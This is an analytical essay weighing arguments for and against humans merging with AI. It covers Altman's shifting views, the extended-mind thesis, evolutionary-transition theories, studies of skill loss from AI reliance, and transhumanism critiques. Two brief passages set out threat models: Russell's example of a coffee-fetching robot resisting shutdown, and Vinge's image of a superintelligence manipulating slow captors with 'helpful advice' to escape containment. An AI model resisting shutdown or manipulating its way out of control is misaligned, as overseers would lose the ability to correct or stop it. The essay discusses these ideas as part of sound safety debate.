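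Ball wants individuals to decide whether to merge with very little interference from the state. His greatest worry is that some won't really be able to refuse, because people who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that governments will probably have to protect those who opt out, which is a large exception for someone so skeptical of regulation. His worry also implies that the pressure to merge would come from other people as well as from machines.

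### From merging to limits

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman no longer described a contest between species. He still expected a merge, but wrote that it "happens slowly". Many people would go on living in much the same way, while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". He suggested working first on alignment, which means making sure that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term, and then on making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of one person, company or country. *Thanks For the Memos*, a reply to the essay, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is clearly that it won't be.

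In May 2026 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and not build "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. He was mostly talking about jobs, and an ordinary chatbot would fit that description. In August he said that "society and the model will evolve together", which sounded more like his 2017 essay. But SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...* (2026) explains that he meant society should steer AI through its choices, whereas in 2017 he had used co-evolution to describe something happening to people whether they chose it or not.

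The larger change came on November 30, when Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman explained why on a podcast released on December 6, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Newsweek*'s *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He said that people need to understand AI well enough to make good predictions about the future, and that what they can't understand may be harder to control. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who found this conclusion hard to accept. He wasn't confident that AI could take over its own improvement without something going wrong for people.

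Altman did not want the limit on AI to be permanent, because "I think people will get smarter". 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, includes his examples of how that might happen. Machines could get better at explaining difficult ideas, biology could produce a breakthrough, or people could use brain-computer interfaces. He wanted to control the gap between people and AI, so the limit could rise as people became more capable.

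Altman still expects people to enhance themselves, partly through interfaces, but he has dropped the idea that nobody can control the pace of machine progress. In 2017 he argued that machines would advance regardless and that people had to merge with them to keep up. His 2026 proposal would limit machines to what people could keep up with. Merging would be one way to raise that limit, and a society that did not want to merge could leave it where it was.

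How to measure the gap between human and machine intelligence is less clear. Altman said OpenAI had proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and had linked the limit to safety tests and to this gap. But perplexity describes only the model, so someone would still have to decide how large a lead over people each score represents.

### Whether a separate superintelligence would be a rival

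Altman's comparison with species is weaker than it looks. Animals compete for territory and food because natural selection favored ancestors that did. A machine has no such ancestry, so it could be intelligent without wanting to dominate.

A better argument for rivalry doesn't depend on evolution. Almost any goal is easier for a machine to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Resisting shutdown would help the robot complete its task, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. A superintelligence could therefore compete with people even if its goal sounded harmless.

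Vinge doubted in 1993 that people could contain a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters, and over several such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also distrusted built-in rules, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favor more dangerous machines. These are good reasons to expect trouble from a machine whose goals conflict with people's, but they don't show that every superintelligence would have such goals.

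### Whether joining removes the conflict

Altman's examples suggest that merging with a machine doesn't make it serve its user's interests. He counted social media as part of the merge, but wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist the behavior the algorithms encouraged. In 2025 he called social media feeds examples of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. A system with the wrong goals could exploit people more through a direct link to the brain than a feed can through a screen.

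Vinge briefly mentioned a more encouraging precedent from biology. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together and both benefit, is a major force in evolution. Her best-known example is mitochondria, which power human cells and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mitochondria are now very numerous, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live on their own, so a union can end a conflict without leaving both partners in control.

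Merger therefore prevents conflict only if the machine part's goals already match the person's. Getting them to match is the alignment problem, which Altman put first in his 2025 plan. But if engineers could solve it for a machine inside someone's head, they could probably solve it for a separate machine too, and people would no longer need to merge for safety. Musk's worry that people would become pets would remain, because even a perfectly aligned AI could still make all the important decisions. The defensive case for merging is therefore stronger as an argument for keeping people in charge of decisions than for avoiding a war between species.

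### Whether the interface would arrive in time

Forecasts by Altman and Kurzweil suggest that superintelligence would arrive some years before most people could merge with it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman expected the cognitive capacity inside data centers to exceed human capacity outside them, potentially by late 2028. In his 2025 essay, he mentioned "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" only as something that people might have discovered by 2035. Kurzweil is more confident and expects people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

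AI might shorten the wait by helping to design the devices. But an AI that could do this much faster than human engineers might already be the rival that people wanted to merge with for protection, and people would have to trust it to design devices for their brains. Testing on patients would also take time, however fast the AI could think. Ball's wearable devices could arrive sooner, though they read the brain much less precisely than implants. A limit like the one Altman now favors would help more than any of these, since it would hold AI back until people were ready.

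### Russell's objection

Russell accepts much of the case for worrying about superintelligence. He compares people's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. But he rejects merger as the answer. If humans need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, he writes, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere along the line. He would correct the mistake by changing how engineers build AI. His machines would aim only to satisfy human preferences, would be uncertain what those preferences are, and would learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

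Russell asks why people should have to alter themselves at all to be safe from something they chose to build. One reply is that merging needn't involve surgery, since Ball's devices sit outside the head and Kurzweil's nanobots would arrive in the bloodstream, but this doesn't answer his question.

A better reply is that not everyone chose to build AI. People who think it is a mistake can't stop others from building it, and may still need to merge with machines for protection. Vinge thought that every advance in automation gave such an advantage that a ban would only ensure someone else got there first. Ball added that strict limits would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to police software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing.

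Altman's proposal weakens that reply, because the head of a leading AI company now thinks limits are possible. The investor Ben Horowitz, who cohosted the December podcast, pointed out that no company can stop on its own and that all the leading laboratories would have to act together. Altman said OpenAI was discussing the idea with other laboratories, and he was fairly optimistic about an agreement because many people shared Horowitz's concerns. Shared concern is only a start, but Altman offered less hope of stopping the process in 2017.

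Musk and Buterin also reply to Russell that a safe machine might still reduce people to pets. Altman shares the worry. He said on the podcast that the AI industry had in effect been offering people material abundance in exchange for their freedom and their ability to shape the future, and that this was the wrong direction as well as bad publicity. Russell also fears that people will become dependent on machines and stop learning how to run their own civilization. He regards this as mainly a cultural problem, so he wants people to value their own competence more. That seems reasonable to try before brain implants, though it would not help people follow decisions beyond any human mind.

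### Vinge's warning about amplified humans

Even if merging worked, it might only replace dangerous machines with dangerous people. Vinge feared that an enhanced person might be less gentle than a mind built from scratch, because the person would keep "a kernel based on fang and talon". He did think that people no longer need to treat competition as so deadly, because losers in the modern world can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. But someone with an ordinary brain couldn't copy a method that only an amplified mind can understand.

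His comparison is partly out of date, because leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are not built from scratch as he imagined. They may pick up some human faults along with human knowledge. But an amplified person at least starts with attachments to family and friends, and has a body, so can be physically arrested.

The best reply to Vinge is that many people could be amplified at once, so that they can keep one another in check. Altman's wish to spread superintelligence widely follows the same logic. Human societies already control dangerous people in roughly this way. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others, and this rough equality gives everyone a reason to accept common rules. Amplified people would have the same reason if they were roughly equal.

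They would have much less reason to make rules with people who had not merged. At best, Vinge hoped those people would receive "benign treatment", perhaps including the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". The humans who merged would then have escaped being controlled by more powerful beings, but they would control the humans who had not.

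## The view that humans and machines are already one system

Vinge's fear for people who don't merge assumes that some people will stay separate from machines. Other writers think hardly anyone is separate now, because people do much of their thinking with tools and most societies would starve without machines. Altman's claim that the merge began with phones is a recent version of this idea, but there are older and more careful ones. Some philosophers argue that a person's mind can include their tools. Other thinkers have compared civilization and its technology to a single living thing, and a few biologists now ask whether humans and AI could become a new kind of organism.

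### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The extended mind* (1998), imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her. This would mean that some of Otto's beliefs are outside his head.

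Clark and Chalmers reason that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside it. They use the example of Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the mind, but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. A future player might have a brain implant that turns the image just as fast. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why it should matter whether the process happens inside the skull. On this view, a machine can be part of a person's mind without being surgically implanted.

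Humans and machines also do not need a fast connection to form one system. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose biological memory has a poor link to the rest of her brain. She recalls the address more slowly than Inga, but she still believes it. The low bandwidth that worries Musk would therefore make a combined mind work less well, but would not prevent it from existing.

Clark and Chalmers did not claim that consciousness spreads into the notebook. They also named four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it earlier. They thought the Internet would probably fail this test except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many more people fit that description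 now than in 1998. (Clark was apparently surer of the thesis than Chalmers, since a footnote explains that the order of their names reflects how strongly each believed it.)

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argued that humans have always been cyborgs, or combinations of living and artificial parts, because their brains readily adapt to whatever tools they grow up with. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he applied this argument to AI systems that produce text and images, writing that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". He doesn't think every such system is good for people, so he wants them to practice "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning good habits for deciding which outside resources to trust. If Clark is right, people can choose which technologies they merge with, but they can't really avoid merging with some.

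### Whether relying on a tool makes it part of the mind

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the standard objection, which is that a mind can rely on something that isn't part of it. Thinking depends on the heart, for example, but nobody concludes that the heart thinks. Adams and Aizawa joked that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

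Clark replied that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and that what matters is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that does. This answer is fair because he and Chalmers never argued from reliance alone. They count the notebook as part of the mind because it does the job of a memory, which the heart does not. But Adams and Aizawa also doubt that a notebook works enough like a memory. For instance, people recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, whereas a notebook preserves them all equally well. Clark thinks a Martian could lack such quirks and still remember things. The two sides mainly disagree about how similar two things must be for both to count as memory, and an experiment is unlikely to settle that.

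The practical consequences matter more than the label. Clark and Chalmers pointed out that if tools can be part of a person, interfering with someone's tools may be as serious as interfering with the person. New Scientist describes an experiment in which researchers secretly added a word to lists that people had typed as a memory aid, and few participants noticed. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps make it part of his mind, but it also lets anyone who can edit the notebook change his beliefs. The company that runs a chatbot has that power over millions of people.

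A chatbot resembles Otto's notebook in that a heavy user always has it within reach and may accept its answers without checking them. But Otto wrote his entries himself, whereas a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for thinking that falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes. If a writer accepts a chatbot's ending to a half-finished sentence, the writer may not know afterward whose idea it was.

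Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, offers a stricter test than Clark and Chalmers do, with five levels of integration. At the lowest level, AI is a tool that people could give up without changing their mental habits. AI commonly reaches the next level, where it finds and organizes information while people set the goals and judge the results. As integration deepens, people and AI develop stable routines and then build up a shared record that affects what both do later. At the highest level, they would maintain the same memories together. If the person remembered an event differently, the AI's record would change, and what the AI retrieved would alter the person's later memories and plans. Shi lists this level as "not established". People can depend completely on a navigation system without coming close to this level, and Otto's notebook would probably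 not reach it either, because it revises nothing.

### Civilization as a living thing

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, believed that evolution had covered the Earth with a layer of life and then with a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. His best-known account, *The Phenomenon of Man*, appeared in 1955, after his death. He expected that as the population grew on a planet of fixed size, people would draw closer together until human minds converged at an "Omega Point", which he associated with God. In a 1947 essay he wrote that radio, television and early electronic computers were helping to form the noosphere.

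Human thought clearly now forms a worldwide network with large effects on the planet, but Teilhard's prediction of convergence is much more doubtful. It would count against him if people became more connected without becoming more united, and so far global communication seems to have spread quarrels as well as agreement. But he set no date for the Omega Point, so a believer can always say it is still to come. In a 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar dismissed most of the book as nonsense.

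Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, made a similar claim without the theology in *Metaman: The Merging of Humans and Machines into a Global Superorganism* (1993). Metaman is his name for humanity and its technology as one organism, in which people correspond to cells, libraries to memory and mass media to consciousness. Stock expected Metaman to join people more closely to machines and perhaps to reproduce by spreading into space. He thought its growth would help people overcome famines and floods.

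The reviewer Patric Hedlund cited the Yugoslav wars as evidence that Metaman might not be able to stop its parts from destroying one another, as one would expect an organism to do. Cells sometimes harm the body too, as in cancer, so a war doesn't refute Stock's comparison of Metaman to an organism. A larger difference is that animals' organs work together because ancestors whose organs cooperated left more offspring. Metaman has no ancestors or rivals, so natural selection can't have made its parts cooperate.

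Kevin Kelly, a cofounder of *Wired* magazine, concentrated on the machines. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he used the word "technium" for all technology as one connected, evolving system, including institutions and ideas as well as devices. Kelly counted six kingdoms of life, such as plants and animals, and described the technium as a seventh. Dan Brown later used this idea in his novel *Origin*. Kelly wrote that technology "wants" things, meaning that it tends in a certain direction whatever individual people prefer. He pointed out that inventors often have the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

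Simultaneous inventions suggest that existing technology largely determines what people can invent next, but they don't show that technology is alive. A biological kingdom is a branch of a family tree, whereas engineers made the smartphone by combining telephones, cameras and computers, which have separate histories. Phones don't make other phones either, and Kelly described humans as the reproductive organs of technology. His seventh kingdom is therefore a metaphor, but historians can test his claim about direction. They would have evidence against it if isolated societies usually developed technologies in very different orders. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who reviewed the book for *The New York Times*, objected that evolution has no goal that technology could continue, and called Kelly's view "neo-mystical progressivism".

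### Whether humans and AI could become one organism

Biologists have a more exact test for whether separate things have become one. In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, organisms that used to reproduce separately begin to reproduce as a unit, so natural selection acts on the unit. This happened when one ancient microbe took in another whose descendants became mitochondria, and again when single cells formed animals.

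Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, thinks AI is another such transition. He argues this in the last chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which is online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. He uses three features of a transition identified by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, but humans and AI share only some of them.

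| Feature of a transition | Humans and AI so far |
|---|---|
| Things that once reproduced separately can now do so only together | Absent. People have children without AI, and AI systems never reproduced on their own. |
| The parts specialize | Present in many kinds of work, though AI keeps taking over tasks that people used to do. |
| Information passes on in a new way, which creates a new kind of selection | Partly present. Companies can copy a trained AI system exactly, but parents don't pass one on to their children. |

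Agüera y Arcas argues mainly that humans already depend on machines to survive. He describes the Industrial Revolution as a symbiosis between humans and heat engines, which allowed far more people to live than human and animal labor could support. Electronics deepened the dependence. He expects that mass death would follow if a nuclear explosion in space destroyed the electronics of the United States today. The same explosion would not have been a catastrophe in 1924, because only half of American households had electricity. Even now, it would not matter to the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can walk into the jungle with nothing and come out with food.

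People do depend on machines, but that isn't enough for a transition. In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel asks whether human societies are turning into organisms. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, he finds that societies have grown larger and their members more specialized, but no group has specialized in reproduction as queen bees have. People can become unable to live without their society, or its machines, and still have children as individuals.

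Agüera y Arcas has some evidence that cooperation can produce new things that reproduce, starting from almost nothing. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes an experiment he presented in a talk, which used random bytes and a programming language with eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs that copied themselves appeared and became more complex. This shows that reproduction can arise without a designer, but the programs did not have to combine with people, who already reproduce in their own way.

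In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes a hypothetical society in which everyone must carry an AI device and parents must copy its contents to their children's devices. Each pair of human and AI would then differ from other pairs and have offspring that resembled it. If some pairs had more children than others, natural selection would act on the pairs. Tools such as hammers have also changed human lives, but Rainey thinks AI would create dependence much faster because it learns from its user and responds at once.

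He supports this with an experiment on red and green bacteria, which look yellow when evenly mixed. His colleagues grew mixed communities in 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to start two new ones. The mixture survived 35 rounds, whereas the faster-growing green bacteria took over completely when the researchers chose communities at random. Selection among groups can therefore overcome competition within them. But 35 rounds took only 70 days, and 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. AI systems now go out of date within a few years, so a child would probably inherit the parents' data and settings and use them with a completely different system.

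In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a journal article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* They imagine AI coordinating people's memory, behavior and decisions while people provide bodies, energy and reproduction. According to a Santa Fe Institute brief, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, they think AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, including AI's influence on whom people choose as partners. That could affect who has children, but contraception has affected this far more without being considered part of a single organism with its users.

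In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey writes that current language models can change the conditions in which humans evolve, but cannot form a new individual with them because the combination doesn't reproduce. Forming one would require AI that children inherit, or AI that reproduces itself and forms lasting partnerships with people. He also suggests that companies, which don't ordinarily reproduce, could begin to do so with the help of AI. A company might store its routines and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new company, and hire people who comply with it. Companies can multiply much faster than people, so researchers might be able to test this within a few decades by checking whether "offspring" companies resemble their parents and whether the resemblance helps them survive.

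Supporters of the idea disagree about what humans would lose. Hochberg says "many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey warns that the side that starts a transition need not end up in control, so humans could become the mitochondria of the new organism, essential but subordinate. Agüera y Arcas thinks it makes little sense to ask which species is in charge. For example, wheat ties farmers to their fields even though they control it. He admits that AI differs from wheat because it can model human behavior, including the wish to dominate. Rainey's warning is more useful, since people care about their own freedom as well as the stability of the larger organism.

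### What reliance does to people

Clark and Chalmers observed that removing an outside part of a thinking system reduces what the system can do, much as removing part of the brain would. Researchers have begun to test what people can do without AI after relying on it.

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025. They asked 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, to write short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no help. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and measured how strongly different regions appeared to work together. This apparent coordination was strongest in people who wrote without help and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting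 from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and those who had written without help used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connections than practiced unaided writers had. Kosmyna's team suggested that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt" that later weakens people's skills.

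The study is weak evidence for lasting harm. Only nine people switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, and they were doing it for the first time in the study, whereas the comparison group had already practiced it. Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticized the team's analysis of the brain recordings and its inconsistent reporting of results. Weaker connections might simply mean that the work took less effort, which is a reason to use a tool. The ChatGPT users' trouble quoting their own essays is easier to interpret. Many of them apparently never took in what their essays said, whereas Otto's notebook contains things he once knew.

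*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, gives better evidence from a much larger experiment, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A third group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and did not reveal answers. They did 127% better in practice than students who practiced without AI, and about as well as them on the exam. The researchers assigned classes to the three groups at random, so the chatbot probably caused the difference. The result also suggests that much of the harm depends on how the AI helps.

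Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who did not. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

Experts may lose skills they already have. In Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths and some after. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

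Research on how AI affects students' thinking is more divided. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomized study in which students who used ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did less to plan and check their own work. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness". The review also cites work that found small to medium benefits for higher-order thinking when AI offered feedback and alternatives. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, think the danger is that AI will do students' thinking for them.

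People can also learn from a machine that outperforms them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go from 1950 to 2021. After AI programs began to beat the best humans, the players made better decisions and more original moves. Clark cites this in his 2025 paper as a reason for hope. However, professional Go players have unusually strong reasons to study a machine's moves, because they can't use the machine during a match. A student who expects to always have a chatbot has much less reason to learn from it.

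Even when AI helps individuals, it may make a group less varied. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) describes an experiment in which readers judged stories written with AI suggestions more creative than stories written without them, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. In another study, Indian writers who used a Western model's suggestions moved toward Western styles. Agüera y Arcas credits humanity's greatest achievements to groups of people who know different things, so this loss of variety could weaken the collective intelligence he expects AI to strengthen.

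## The case that merging would harm people and divide them

Critics of merger fear harms that would be much harder to undo than a student's overreliance on a chatbot. Some think that merged people would stop being human, or that the human species would end. Others worry about who would get the technology, who would own it, and who could see what it records. Critics often make several of these complaints in the same article, but each needs its own answer, and some apply only to uploading.

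### Whether merged people would still be human

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who cofounded Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in 1998 and got a partial draft of Kurzweil's next book. It described people becoming nearly immortal by joining with robots, and Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He explained why in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for *Wired*. He asked how likely people would be to remain themselves, or even human, if they downloaded themselves into their technology. He thought a robotic existence would probably not be like a human one "in any sense that we understand".

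Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and did not think he had succeeded. He concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things, so he doubted that a robotic future would turn out as planned. He also objected to Kurzweil's pursuit of eternity, one of four utopian dreams that the French writer Jacques Attali had described, along with liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy was more drawn to fraternity, which ties each person's happiness to that of others.

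Merger takes up only a small part of Joy's essay. He worried more that a small group could release germs or tiny machines that copy themselves. He thought the breakthrough needed to build such machines was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not come by 2020. The missed date is a reason to distrust his timing, but it doesn't answer his question about what people would lose.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama was more concerned about equality. When *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. In *Transhumanism* (Fukuyama, 2004), he argues that equal rights rest on a belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin color, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. If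 some people made themselves superior, he asks, what rights would they claim, and what rights would they have compared with everyone else? He was writing mainly about drugs and genes, but the question applies even more strongly to someone who does most of their thinking in a data center.

Fukuyama also argues that people's good traits depend on their bad ones. He says people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. He offers no evidence for the claim about jealousy, but medicine supports his general point that changing one trait can change others. Some Parkinson's patients start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to process rewards. Doctors can usually deal with this by lowering the dose. A reversible merger would therefore be much less dangerous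 than a permanent one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, replied to Fukuyama in an essay also titled *Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 2004). He denied that equal rights depend on a single human essence. Fukuyama's own history of rights supports Bostrom. Fukuyama points out that the American Declaration of Independence left out women and black people in 1776. Sharing a human essence with the men it included didn't protect them, and they got legal equality because people fought for it.

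*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) addresses the fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself. Bostrom argues that dignity lies in "what we are and what we have the potential to become" (quoted in First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*), not in ancestry. People today live very differently from their hunter-gatherer ancestors without having lost their dignity. This shows that even great changes need not degrade people, though it doesn't show which changes would.

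Bostrom also considers the fear that posthumans would threaten ordinary people. He points out that modern societies already hold people of very different abilities to the same laws, and he expects a continuous range of modified people rather than two separate species. But the differences among people today are tiny compared with the millionfold gain that Kurzweil forecasts. First Things, a religious magazine, takes Bostrom to mean that nobody needs to fear the posthuman future if everyone agrees that all forms of posthumanity have equal dignity. That would depend most on the most powerful posthumans, who would have the least need to agree.

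Uploading would make equality difficult even if everyone did agree. Suppose each uploaded mind has one vote, and a rich one makes a thousand copies of itself the night before an election. If the copies can vote, anyone who can pay for enough computers can buy the result. If they can't, they are a class of persons without equal rights. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discussed this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). The problem comes from copying, so it would arise even if uploads were no more intelligent than anyone else.

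The Catholic Church has a different basis for equal dignity. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican declared that every human person has infinite dignity, whatever their state or situation. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about defending humanity in an age of AI. If dignity doesn't depend on ability, the intelligence people gain by merging gives them no more dignity than those who refuse. This protects those who refuse more firmly than Fukuyama's argument does, but only among people who accept it. Catholic teaching also treats a person as a unity of body and soul, which is hard to reconcile with a human being who exists as software.

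### Whether uploading would be extinction under another name

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks uploading would end humanity even if it worked perfectly. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), they argue that uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits almost instantly. The boundaries between individuals would weaken until everyone merged into one "hive mind". Torres classifies such beings as a new species, "digital posthumans", because they would differ so much from biological humans. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that Altman's way of saving people from being killed by a superintelligence would still make humanity extinct, because they would become something other than *Homo sapiens*.

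Torres accepts pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease, and even describes the first toolmakers as rudimentary cyborgs. But they object to technology that would replace the human condition instead of improving it. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), they point out that transhumanists themselves disagree about this. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, wants to transform the human body radically but would rather keep it than become a computer program.

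The argument about a new species counts mainly against uploading. Someone with electrodes in their brain can still have children with someone without them, which is the usual biological test of whether two animals belong to one species. Kurzweil's link to the cloud is a harder case, because machines would do most of the thinking for a body that was still human.

The obvious reply to Torres is that a change people choose is not a death. Latin died out as an everyday language because its speakers gradually changed it, over centuries, into Italian, Spanish and French. Paleontologists call it "pseudoextinction" when a species disappears only because its descendants have changed enough to get a new name. If everyone freely chose to upload and survived the procedure, the human species would be gone but nobody would have died. People might still regret this, as they regret the loss of a language,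 but it would be very different from an asteroid strike that killed everyone.

This reply works only if people survive the procedure, which Torres doubts. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a very sophisticated form of suicide. The reply also doesn't justify anything that happens to people who refuse to upload.

Torres expects those people to die out. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which posthumans live alongside ordinary humans, from a "replacement view", in which posthumans take over from them. Torres thinks coexistence would soon turn into replacement, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would keep using resources that posthumans wanted for something else. But uselessness alone would not doom humans. People look after relatives who will never work again, and biological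 humans would need few resources if Kurzweil's estimate is right.

Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on a route to extinction that is more plausible because it requires no ill will. Moravec imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what biological humans could pay. Uploaded people who could always use more computing power would push up prices in the same way. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots and support humans "in high style", perhaps for a long time. The survival of ordinary humans would then depend on their keeping enough political power to collect the tax.

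Torres also overstates what Altman said. They write that, by Altman's own account, elites will merge with AI while everyone else faces slavery and then elimination. But in the 2016 interview that Truthdig quotes, Altman said that without a merge, either people would enslave AI or AI would enslave people. He wasn't describing what merged people would do to those who hadn't merged.

### Who would get to merge

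Torres thinks the owners of AI will never let most people join them. Technology billionaires live in gated communities and build bunkers, and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff argues that they want to upload their minds to escape a world they are destroying. "The digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent," Torres writes. But the way a few rich people live is weak evidence of what their companies would sell. In the same article, Torres reports that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. Companies usually make more money from a product that almost everyone buys, so it is more likely that rich and poor would both merge, with better service for those who paid more.

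Earlier technologies offer some support for optimists. A handheld mobile phone cost about $4,000 in 1984, and by 2024 about four in five people aged ten or over owned one, according to the International Telecommunication Union. The internet has spread less evenly. The agency estimated that 93% of people in high-income countries were online in 2024, compared with 27% in low-income countries. Fukuyama's warning that the poorest countries would miss out therefore seems right, at least for the early decades.

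Phones may also be the wrong comparison because they don't require surgery. Brain implants would probably spread more like cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the hearing nerve. US regulators first approved a cochlear implant in 1984, and the number of implants worldwide didn't reach one million until about 2022. The World Health Organization counts more than 430 million people with disabling hearing loss. Many of them would do as well with an ordinary hearing aid, but the gap is still very large. Kurzweil's nanobots would need no surgery, so they might spread faster if they could be built.

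People who merged late would not necessarily stay behind. Suppose the machine part of a merged mind doubles in capacity every sixteen months, the rate at which Kurzweil found that computing was getting cheaper. In ten years it would double 7.5 times, giving early adopters about 180 times their original machine capacity. But a latecomer who could afford the current version would get all of that at once, just as someone buying a first phone today doesn't have to start with a 1984 model. However, early adopters could have used their ten years far ahead of everyone else to buy land and companies or to change laws, and a latecomer would not get that wealth and influence with the device.

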